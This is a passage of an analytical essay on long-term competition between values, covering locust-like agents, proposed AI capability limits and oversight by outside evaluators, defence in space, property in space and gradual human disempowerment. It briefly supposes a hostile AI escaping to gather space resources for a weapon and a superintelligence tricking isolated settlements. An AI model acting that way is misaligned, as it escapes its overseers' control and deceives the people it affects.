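It would be easier never to create locusts. After Carlsmith's talk, an audience member suggested that everyone else could agree to permit any values except locust-like ones. This would lock in very little. Religions, philosophies and ways of life could go on changing, and the agreement would exclude only values that would otherwise overrun the rest. Carlsmith agreed that it would help if only a narrow range of values turned out to be dangerous, but he thought people would first have to examine all the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

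Somebody would have to decide who counts as a locust. If the existing powers decided, each would be tempted to call its fastest-growing rivals locusts. The word adds to the temptation because it makes the beings in question sound like pests, which is why Carlsmith came to regret using it. An independent court would be fairer, if the powers obeyed it when it ruled against them.

The court could judge values or conduct. Locusts are dangerous because of their values, but those who knew about the ban would hide them. Suppose one agent in 10,000 is a locust, and a test detects 99% of locusts while wrongly flagging 1% of other agents. Among a million agents, it would catch 99 of the 100 locusts and flag 9,999 innocent agents, so only about 1% of the flagged agents would be locusts. The one locust it missed might still be dangerous if it could copy itself. A second, independent test would clear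 most of the innocent agents, but at this scale even a very good system would do a lot of harm if the penalty were deletion or permanent confinement.

An agreement could judge societies by their conduct, which would avoid the need to determine their values. It might forbid anyone to destroy a star system for fuel or to grow faster than a set rate. But a locust could comply until its probes were too far away to stop, and a peaceful society that expanded quickly because it feared its neighbours would break the rule. To work before a launch, the rule would also have to cover preparations such as large stocks of fuel, which peaceful societies will have too.

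The ban would also be under steady pressure to widen. Another audience member said that the first dangerous agents will probably be half-locusts, which value growth for its own sake among other things. Carlsmith replied that competition would still push them further in that direction. He also mentioned the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism already tends towards pursuing power as an end in itself. If Land is right, a strict ban might apply to ordinary companies.

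Removing the most competitive values also leaves the second most competitive ones in the lead. In the earlier example of Bostrom's tax, a group that started with 1% of resources and grew two percentage points faster than the rest matched their combined resources in about 230 years. Suppose the powers ban that group, and the next fastest also starts with 1% but grows only one point faster than the rest. It matches them in ln 99 / 0.01 years, or about 460. The ban usefully doubles the time available, but the powers must then either extend it to the second group or accept that this group will eventually hold most of the resources.

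A written comment on the talk raised a different kind of exception. If it is possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path, an agent with very few resources could do it. Preventing that might require policing every region, whatever its inhabitants valued. The agreement would then have to cover much more than a ban on locusts.

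### Limits on AI as a test case

AI companies and governments are now trying out early versions of such agreements. A detailed draft treaty from 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would cap the computation used to train a model and have inspectors track the specialised chips used for training. The drafters think developers are not on course to make such systems safe in time, but they add that governments might back a halt for other reasons.

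The companies' proposals are looser. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that on average gives the right next word a probability of about one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adopted the idea. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did.

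In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also explained that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself, because it measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve problems and write code but leaves this score unchanged. Companies that had reached the limit could therefore keep competing by putting more effort into the later stage, which the agreement would not measure.

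The treaty's cap on computation has a similar gap. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, after three years a fixed cap would allow a model that once would have needed 6³ = 216 times the permitted computation. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would advance superintelligence or undermine verification. That closes the gap, but inspectors must then evaluate research as well as count chips, and a mistaken ban is harder to discover when nobody may do the research.

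### What outsiders can check

Hidden information is a practical problem for these companies too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought shared standards were urgent enough to outweigh this. Both companies chose to release these curves about themselves, and an agreement would need somebody else to check them.

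For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether they mattered. A rival could therefore learn METR's conclusions but could not check the reasoning behind them, which is the problem zero-knowledge proofs are meant to solve.

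In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It also proposes to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in legislation, including audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law would also bind companies that had not volunteered, at least in the country that passed it.

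OpenAI's proposal leaves most questions of enforcement open. Constantin reports that it does not specify the first limit, the inspector or the penalty for breaking the rules. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but names no body to make the decision. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the plan a fancy way of proposing no limits. This judges OpenAI's intentions too harshly, since the company reports having paused work on its most capable models in September at a real cost to itself. But its rivals know that a company that sets its own limit can also relax it.

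A binding promise between the companies might be illegal. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI down. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

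American antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors and is more lenient when companies make similar decisions independently. In Kaplan's description of Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits individually, which may be safer in court. It is also weaker, because no company would have an obligation to the others. There is good reason to restrict agreements to hold back a product, since they can harm customers whatever motive the companies give. A government could resolve this by setting the limits itself or by publicly approving a specific agreement.

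Even a lawful agreement among today's leaders would leave out many developers. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get all the leading developers to agree. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones anyone can download, to increasingly approach today's frontier. The companies in the agreement could stay below a limit only as long as they were willing to let outsiders overtake them. Members of the public would live with the results but have no part in an agreement between companies.

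### How an agreement could harden

OpenAI wrote in its post that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and a deal among the leading companies could undo that. A cap on capability alone doesn't protect the leaders from competition, because companies below the cap can keep improving until they reach it. The required safeguards are more likely to protect them. If proving a model safe costs $1 billion, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 2% of it, and a newcomer with $2 billion spends half. The leaders could also choose tests that suit their own methods. Public funding for the tests would reduce the leaders' cost advantage, and having an outside body choose the tests would make them less likely to favor the leaders' methods.

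Treaties can preserve an old division of power for a long time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear-armed states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. Its members made it permanent in 1995, and nobody can amend it without the consent of all five. It has probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, but India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons outside it, and North Korea left. An AI treaty that let only its founders run advanced systems might work similarly, but the founders would have a far more valuable privilege to defend.

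Freezing each party's share can also undermine the agreement itself. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. A treaty that divided the world's resources according to wealth in 1700 would have given Britain very little, and a century later Britain would have had the motive and the means to break it. An agreement to divide the galaxies would face the same problem over a much longer period. Revising the shares regularly would help, but if they depended only on power, each party would again have a reason to race.

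The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handled revision better. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote. Countries also had reasons to join, because poorer members got extra time to comply and later received money to help, while countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. An AI treaty would be harder, because nobody expected to gain global dominance by making ozone-damaging chemicals, and industry found substitutes for them.

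Enforcement could still turn an agreement into a government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, can withhold technical help, but it has no army to send against a state that defies it. Assadi writes that such organisations would have become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. If this body could only inspect and report, its members would have to act on its findings. But if it could shut down any data centre in the world, it would hold much of a singleton's power, even if its founders meant it only to supervise a treaty.

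The members could keep control of their own forces and act together when inspectors found a violation. With five equally strong powers, any four could restrain the fifth, but no official could restrain a member without persuading the others. This is slower than a central police force and might fail against a locust that doubled every few days. It also depends on the members staying roughly equal in strength. If one came to hold more than half of the total strength, the other four could no longer force it to comply, and the agreement would depend on that member's restraint.

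## Dividing resources behind strong defences

If defending territory took far fewer resources than conquering it, each community could live by its own values without relying on its rivals to sign or keep a treaty. This approach needs the least coordination of all the remedies for value erosion.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls the condition "defence dominance" and notes that it has never lasted. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers developed weapons that overcame them.

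Assadi's example of the Andaman Islanders shows how such protection can end. The islanders had done nothing to win their safety and could not restore it once ships could reach them. Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, when the Great Andamanese numbered several thousand. Epidemics and violence followed, and by the 1960s only about twenty remained. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by foraging and drive visitors off with arrows, but arrows would not stop a modern state. They and their way of life are safe mainly because Indian law forbids anyone to approach the island.

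A community that expects defence to gain the advantage eventually could compete as hard as its rivals until then, and start living by its own values once it was safe. Assadi describes this strategy but isn't sure people would accept it, because they would have to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future. They would also have to keep their original values through a long period of competition, and people who worry about value erosion doubt they could.

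### Why attack might be harder in space

Distance is the simplest reason to expect strong defences in space. Whoever reaches a star first can use all of its energy and spend a small part of it on weapons. An attacker has to send its forces across light-years, against a defender who may have had thousands of years to prepare.

The expansion of the universe could eventually protect groups of galaxies from each other completely. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which Assadi cites, describes how the expansion carries these groups apart ever faster. In tens of billions of years, nothing that leaves one group will be able to reach another, even at the speed of light.

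Some colonies would lose touch with their origin much sooner. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) considers a civilisation that spreads outward at a steady speed until the rest of the universe is out of reach. If that speed is about 26% of the speed of light, half of the volume it finally occupies can never send a message home. The calculation behind this figure is short. A message has to cover the same distance back that the ship covered on the way out, and for distant colonies there isn't enough time left. With *v* as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of the volume that can report home is

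1 / (1 + *v*)³

At 90% of the speed of light, this comes to about 15%. The share that can send a question home and receive an answer is 1 / (1 + 2*v*)³, or less than 5% at that speed. The home galaxy would be safe from the other colonies but would never learn what they had become.

The expansion of the universe will never separate our galaxy from its neighbours, because gravity holds them together. Rival powers in the Milky Way and Andromeda would therefore remain within reach of each other for as long as they survived, and this group of galaxies is large enough to sustain a long war.

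### Reasons for doubt

People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, and he says their confidence astonishes him. He doesn't claim to know whether they are right. Nobody has fought such a war, and some simple physics favours the attacker.

A one-kilogram object travelling at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If someone launched it from 100 light-years away, the light from the launch would arrive only about a year before the object did. Defenders might destroy it by scattering dust in its path, but they would have to detect it first. A planet can't dodge, and the most efficient large structures in space may not be able to either. If so, a community that wanted to be safe would have to build less productive ones.

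Even a large defensive advantage may not be enough against a rival that keeps growing. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a successful attack costs 100 times what the defender has spent. A community that devotes 5% of its wealth to defence can then hold off a rival that devotes half of its wealth to the attack, provided that the rival is less than

(100 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 10

times as rich. If the two start out equal and the rival grows two percentage points a year faster, it passes that limit in ln 10 / 0.02 years, or about 115. The community can then raise its defence spending, which makes it poorer, or expand as well, which means joining the competition it wanted to avoid. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* makes a similar argument about AI systems that guard the Earth. If a hostile AI escaped and used the resources of space to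 build a decisive weapon, defenders who had stayed at home might be unable to stop it.

The danger stops increasing once nobody has room left to grow, so defence is more reliable after everything has an owner than while resources are still being divided.

### Where the 20% comes from

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk was less worried than he was. The commenter put the chance that defence will dominate in space at about 80%, and concluded that doing nothing at all about locust-like agents would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The calculation is

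0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

The zero stands for the share of value lost to locusts if defence dominates, and the one for the share lost if it doesn't. Both are extreme. If other powers managed to contain the locusts half the time even where attack had the advantage, the expected loss would fall to 10%. The zero is harder to defend. By "defence dominant", the commenter meant roughly that whoever reaches resources first can cheaply keep them from others. This protects locusts' holdings as well as everyone else's. If locusts reached a quarter of the galaxies first, the expected loss would be

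0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

which is twice the original estimate.

The estimate also leaves out attacks that aren't meant to capture anything. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that no border would stop. The commenter treated it as a separate problem and thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that somebody could trigger it.

### Borders do not protect what nobody owns

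Almost everything in the universe is still unclaimed, and defending one star does not reserve any others. Unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first, and communities that burn little fuel, or think for a long time before launching, may arrive late. Secure borders around finished colonies would not slow the race that Hanson modelled and might intensify it by making each gain permanent.

A small difference in speed can decide who gets a distant galaxy. Suppose two fleets leave the solar system together for a galaxy a billion light-years away, one at half the speed of light and the other 1% faster. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the faster fleet arrives about 20 million years earlier. The energy needed for launches would not limit the faster side to a few targets, either. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft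 at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach.

The same figures are somewhat encouraging for people who want to reflect before launching ships. If a community waited 10,000 years and used the time to make its ships 1% faster than its rival's, it would overtake the rival's fleet after about half a million light-years. The rival would reach the Milky Way's stars first, since the galaxy is only about 100,000 light-years across, but the community would reach Andromeda first. It would keep that lead only if the rival never launched a second, better fleet.

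A civilisation that waits also loses resources when it has no rivals. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the expansion of the universe will carry most of the matter that the civilisation could have colonised out of reach. That loss is very slow, so the pressure to hurry would come mainly from competitors, some of whom may not be human. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) calculates where the border would form between two civilisations that began far apart. Almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would mean that it limits our expansion to some extent, because it would have spread much further by the time its light reached us.

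### A first division that never changes

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* wondered whether immortal rulers with conflicting values would keep fighting until some had eliminated the others, so that natural selection continued. Strong defences would prevent this, but for the same reason, whoever first acquires a star system may keep it forever if defence dominates.

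Forethought considers several ways of distributing the stars, each of which favours somebody. Under "finders keepers", whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins take nearly everything. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. Officials could instead allocate stars according to a principle, but if they chose a bad one, nobody could later correct the result by force. The decision could come soon after AI begins to accelerate technology, well before people agree on what would be fair.

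Exclusion could begin much closer to Earth. The United States now conducts 50% more launches than at the height of the space race, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX alone carries out five of every six. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast that Forethought released in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites.

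A country might also try to block launches with debris, though this looks difficult. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that debris now destroys about one in every two million rockets passing through low orbit. After a very bad accidental build-up of debris, a rocket might face an average of 0.25 fatal collisions on the way up. Its chance of getting through would still be e^(−0.25), or 78%, so each successful launch would cost about 28% more. Blocking conventional rockets would take roughly a million tons of debris, of the size and at the altitudes most dangerous to them, compared with about 15,000 tons of human-made objects in orbit today. Better shielding would raise that amount, and nobody could put so much material into orbit in secret.

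Starting first may be more effective than shutting others out. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a race to surround the Sun with solar collectors, in which machines use the energy they gather to build more machines. It estimates that the collecting area would grow about eightyfold in four years, so a rival who began four years after a $500 million project would need $40 billion to catch up. Defences might not protect the rival's collectors, because the leader could shade them by building closer to the Sun. One reader objected that anyone with the necessary machines would start immediately, so a gap of several years is unlikely. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith trying to equip a modern factory, suggesting that it is far from ready for such a project.

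Existing law offers some protection. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* explains that no country may claim outer space. But American law lets companies own what they mine there, and a company can hold a good position without calling it territory. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge warns that private decisions about resource claims, or about safety zones on the Moon, could soon resemble acts of government. It compares this to the East India Company, which took two centuries to bring under control. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a related paper, adds that competing governments tend to support their leading space company when they should be regulating it.

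### Can trade undo the first claims?

Goldstein and Salib think this worry repeats a mistake Marx made about early industry. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, and an owner who holds out for a higher price encourages others to invent a substitute. If a company still has too much power, a democratic government can break it up. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, medium-sized property rights in space to common ownership or an equal share for everyone, even if those rights go to whoever arrives first.

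Past break-ups of concentrated wealth are less reassuring where defences are strong. When an American court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, the company could not have fought off the government, but the owner of a star system that nobody can invade could ignore such an order. Rockefeller's death also passed his fortune to heirs with interests of their own, while a ruler who never ages could keep everything.

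Some owners may also have nothing to gain by selling. In Forethought's *Better Futures* series, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse consider owners who always want more resources, value each additional galaxy as much as the last, and don't mind when they get it. Suppose one of them holds 90 galaxies and another holds 10. Transferring a galaxy would make one owner better off only by making the other worse off, so they would keep the original division.

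Goldstein and Salib reply that such owners can still specialise and innovate. One might study propulsion while the other finds better ways to turn matter into computers, and both would get more from what they own. This could even change each owner's share of the total. In a simple example, one owner has 90 galaxies, the other has 10, and each galaxy yields one unit of whatever its owner wants. If the smaller owner invents a method that raises yields by 20%, the larger owner would gain 18 units by using it. If they split that gain equally, the larger owner ends up with 99 units and the smaller with 12 + 9 = 21, so the smaller owner's share rises from 10% to 17.5%.

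This answers the claim that trade would stop, but only partly answers the claim that first holdings would persist. The inventor's advantage lasts only until the other side makes the same discovery, and nobody can sell new technology once there is none left to discover. Without such sales, specialisation may make both owners richer without changing the 90–10 split. The no-trade argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that both owners rank resources the same way. If one prefers massive stars and the other prefers planets with oceans, they can swap even if neither ever has enough.

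Trade would redistribute resources most where some owners want little. A community that needs only one in a hundred of its stars might sell the rest, and the highest bidder could well be someone who wants to grow without limit. The sale would make the initial division less permanent, but it would also give resources to the kind of agent that strong defences were supposed to keep out. The sellers could attach conditions, but these would be hard to enforce once the buyer had defended its new stars.

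### Bad values behind a safe border

Defences strong enough to stop conquerors would also stop outsiders from freeing people who live under a tyrant. The Nazis might have stayed in power if their defences had been impregnable. Caplan's account of how totalitarian regimes fall offers some hope, because a divided universe would still contain freer societies for a tyrant's officials to envy. But if falling behind those societies no longer exposed a regime to attack, it could cut off contact with them at little risk.

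Goldstein and Salib's case for moral progress has the same weak point. They argue that people who hide from unwelcome moral truths will lose out, since a prophet who retreats to the desert may die there without followers. But they acknowledge that isolation prevents progress only if it carries no competitive disadvantage, and strong defences would remove much of that disadvantage. Some societies might also have good reasons to isolate themselves. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that settlements might survive a hostile superintelligence by cutting off communication so that it could not trick them, but this would also keep out honest criticism.

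The people inside might not rebel either. Forethought expects a future dictator to rely less on spying than on designing loyal minds, because whoever creates a mind can choose what it wants. It imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Citizens designed to be loyal would not want to leave, so a right to emigrate would do little for them.

Dividing the universe into secure territories limits how far one mistake can spread. A thousand territories might preserve a thousand sets of values, while a world government might preserve only one. Whether this is better depends on how bad the worst territories are. If 99 territories are each worth 1 and the hundredth is a place of torture worth −100, the total is −1, and the hundredth's defences prevent the others from intervening.

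The founders could try to rule this out in advance by agreeing that every territory must ban torture and let its people leave. They could build AI systems into each colony to enforce those terms, since no outside power could do so later. Forethought thinks such treaties are possible in principle if the parties can inspect one another's AI systems. Everyone who might launch a ship would have to accept the terms before the first ship left.

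## Leaving competition in place under markets and democracy

The remedies so far either restrain competition or try to shelter people from it. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets governed by democracies would serve the far future better than any of these, even with advanced AI and settlements around other stars. In their proposal, governments would still tax, redistribute and break up monopolies, and would have to rewrite their voting rules for a world with AI agents.

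They use Marx as a cautionary example. He saw real problems in early industry and expected them to end in crisis, but democracies built welfare states instead, and people whose great-grandparents might have mined coal now operate ultrasound machines. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt also defends liberalism in *The Freedom of Future People*, arguing that people who care about the far future should be liberals, particularly when they are unsure about the facts or about morality.

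The industrial precedent is encouraging, but industrial workers had leverage because their strikes stopped factories and armies needed them as soldiers. The liberal proposal depends heavily on whether citizens would keep comparable leverage once machines could do their work.

### What markets would still do

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is tacit. A commuter may be unable to say what an extra hour of sleep is worth to her, but she reveals it when she chooses between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. AI could process far more data than Soviet planners did, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could discover such knowledge without offering people choices at different prices. An AI that could read preferences from people's brains would weaken their argument, unless preferences don't exist until people have to choose, as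 Hayek sometimes suggested.

They also rely on two theorems from economics. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Governments could also reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting people trade. Even a perfect AI planner therefore couldn't make everyone better off than an ideal market would.

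Goldstein and Salib expect some market failures to shrink. AI could make it easier to detect fraud and monitor contracts, so a factory might bargain over pollution with thousands of neighbours, which is impractical today. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Firms would still have a reason to innovate, because those that stagnated would lose customers.

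But efficiency is a weak standard for anyone worried about value erosion. An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that market competition rewards goodness, because companies have to sell people what they want. He replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them. If one unconscious agent wanted staples and another wanted paperclips, they could trade very successfully, and the result might still be worthless.

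Goldstein and Salib measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences, so they think a future with locked-in values could still go well, as long as the people holding those values kept trading under good government. They reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs at least some powerful agents who are trying to make things good. But they concede that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of particular goods, such as pleasure or friendship, regardless of what anyone prefers. People who worry about erosion usually have such goods in mind. To protect these goods, a liberal has to show, mainly through an argument about democracy, that the people who care about them will keep enough influence.

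### Why leaders with many supporters provide public goods

Markets supply too little of anything that benefits people whether or not they pay for it, which is one reason Bostrom doubted them. Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to explain why democratic leaders make up the shortfall. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out the theory in 2003. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power.

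The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a democracy with majority rule, *S* is large and *W* is just over half of it. In a monarchy where only nobles have a role, both are small. In many autocracies, *S* is large because millions of people may vote in a rigged election, but *W* is a tiny group of generals and officials.

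A leader with a budget *B* can hand it out as private rewards, which gives each supporter *B* / *W*. The leader can also spend it on a public good worth *v* to every person, however many people there are. Supporters prefer the public good when

*v* > *B* / *W*

For example, $1 billion might pay for cleaner air worth $500 to each citizen. A ruler who depends on 1,000 officers could instead give each of them $1 million, so the air stays dirty. A president who needs 10 million voters could give each of them only $100, so cleaner air is the better way to win them over. Cleaner air becomes the better choice above 2 million supporters, because each one's share of the money would then be less than $500.

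The ratio of *W* to *S* matters too. If a ruler needs the support of only 1,000 people out of 10 million, an officer who helps a rival to power can't count on a place in the rival's coalition, so he will stay loyal for a smaller reward and the ruler can keep more of the budget.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should stop working in a much larger society, and a larger *W* does favour public goods. But *W* is the number of people whose support the leader needs in practice, whatever the constitution says. In an interview with Forethought, they discussed how advanced AI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI officials and soldiers would remove the need for a human coalition. A ruler in that position would have a *W* close to zero and, by the same reasoning, no need to provide public goods such as cleaner air.

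The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make an argument about promises that has a similar weakness. They model democracy as a bargain between a rich elite and a poor majority. When revolution threatens, the elite would rather share some of its wealth than risk losing everything. The poor know that the danger will pass and that the elite may then take the money back, so they may revolt anyway. Giving them the vote makes the offer believable, because a vote is much harder to withdraw than a payment. But an elite guarded by machines might have no revolution to fear, and it would then lack that reason to give the poor the vote.

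Goldstein and Salib answer that technology could also make citizens more dangerous to their rulers, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world. This would be an alarming way to save democracy, because Bostrom thinks governments in that situation might need to monitor everyone.

Their argument from error correction is better. Voters can remove a bad government without knowing which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly. The losers accept the result because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and a dictator who never aged could keep a bad one for centuries. They are less hopeful about the idea that large electorates are wiser than individuals, because better technology may make individual predictions very accurate.

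Elections correct mistakes that voters recognise. But value erosion might change the voters themselves, so that each new electorate approves of changes the previous one would have regretted. A democracy could then keep meeting its citizens' standards while losing values that earlier generations cared about.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Businesses would replace workers and then managers with AI because it was cheaper. AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and officials would rely on it to write and interpret laws. These institutions have served people partly because they depended on people, and that dependence would disappear. Losing control in one area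 could lead to losing it in the others, for instance if AI companies spent their profits on shaping policy and public opinion.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave a historical version of this argument in an interview with Wiblin. Like Dafoe, he thinks that educated citizens with political rights made a country stronger, so he attributes the spread of democracy more to competition than to moral enlightenment. If that is right, competition has favoured liberal institutions only while ordinary people were useful.

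Goldstein and Salib reply that if AI displaced most workers, most voters would demand redistribution rather than starve, and in a democracy they would get it. Their spending would then keep the economy producing what they wanted. Human work might also keep some value even if AI were better at every job, because computing power might be scarce enough that its owners would use it for the most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. Wages could then be high, because employers would compare them with what the AI could have earned on other tasks. This argument fails if AI needs the same scarce resources that keep people alive, since machines could then outbid people for land or energy. Carlsmith expects people to be uncompetitive in almost every kind of work in the long run.

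### Oil states and the owners of AI

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the appeal to taxation, arguing that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. A similar problem affects rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states. Their governments spend heavily on citizens but allow them little say, so they are better evidence that resource wealth can weaken representation than that it leaves people destitute.

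Goldstein and Salib think that comparing an AI economy to a rentier state misuses the theory of rentier states. Under the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, a rentier state must get its income mainly from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A Gulf monarchy owns its oil and can extract it without the help of most of its citizens. But if citizens owned the AI systems, a government would depend on their taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production much as workers threaten to strike. Norway has enormous oil revenues but remains responsive to its people because its leaders must win elections and need private companies to help extract the oil.

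The comparison with a strike is doubtful. Strikes work because employers can't easily replace the strikers. A government with obedient police could seize the computers of an owner who refused to pay, and the machines would work just as well for the government. Goldstein and Salib rely on a similar point when they argue that voters could easily expropriate a company that owned all the AI. A government that no longer answered to voters could do so at least as easily. Ownership therefore protects citizens only while courts and elections protect their property. Norway supports this reading, since it was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil.

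Goldstein and Salib fairly complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would own AI. A single system owned by the state would create very different incentives from a few competing companies, or from cheap models that nearly everyone could own. Redistribution would also help determine which of these came about, because people with more money could buy more of the AI economy. In the Forethought interview, Goldstein and Salib reject special taxes on AI and prefer ordinary taxes and transfers.

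Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would keep economic power by owning capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the humans who own capital. If they did earn wages, their numbers could grow until they earned barely enough to pay for their own computing power, leaving them little to save. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than all humans losing it. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main AI powers and companies could lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that, with alignment solved, total disempowerment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

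This would be little comfort to people outside the small group in charge. Kulveit replied that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on capital may starve. Personal AI advisers would help, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and states might gain even more from AI because it would make them better at coordinating. The essay concludes that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

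Kulveit also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Another participant in the debate objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. The objection makes a slow, peaceful loss of power look less likely, but it leaves open whether the nominal owners of an AI economy could end up with as little control as a modern king.

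Wealth may not give people control over culture either. Kulveit points out that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing politics in the United States. If AI shaped what people wanted in this way, markets would still satisfy those wants but would no longer protect the values people started with. Davidson expects some correction, because people harmed by what they watched would visibly do badly and others would avoid copying them. This should work for addictive videos, but it wouldn't help against a change that made people richer and more admired while they lost something they used to value.

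Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of a slow slide contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the slide, and that they leave out people organising against the loss of their livelihoods and votes. This supports Goldstein and Salib's belief that societies adapt. But Jedlička expects the adaptation to involve serious conflict, which could begin before the technology arrives, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it. Liberal institutions would have to survive that conflict to manage what came afterwards.

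### Less scrupulous rivals

A liberal state that handled all this well at home would still face competition from other states. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too little evidence to show which possible political system is the most competitive. Much of their success came from markets, which autocracies can have too. Democracy itself helps more by removing bad leaders, which may save a country from a ruinous war or a failed economic plan.

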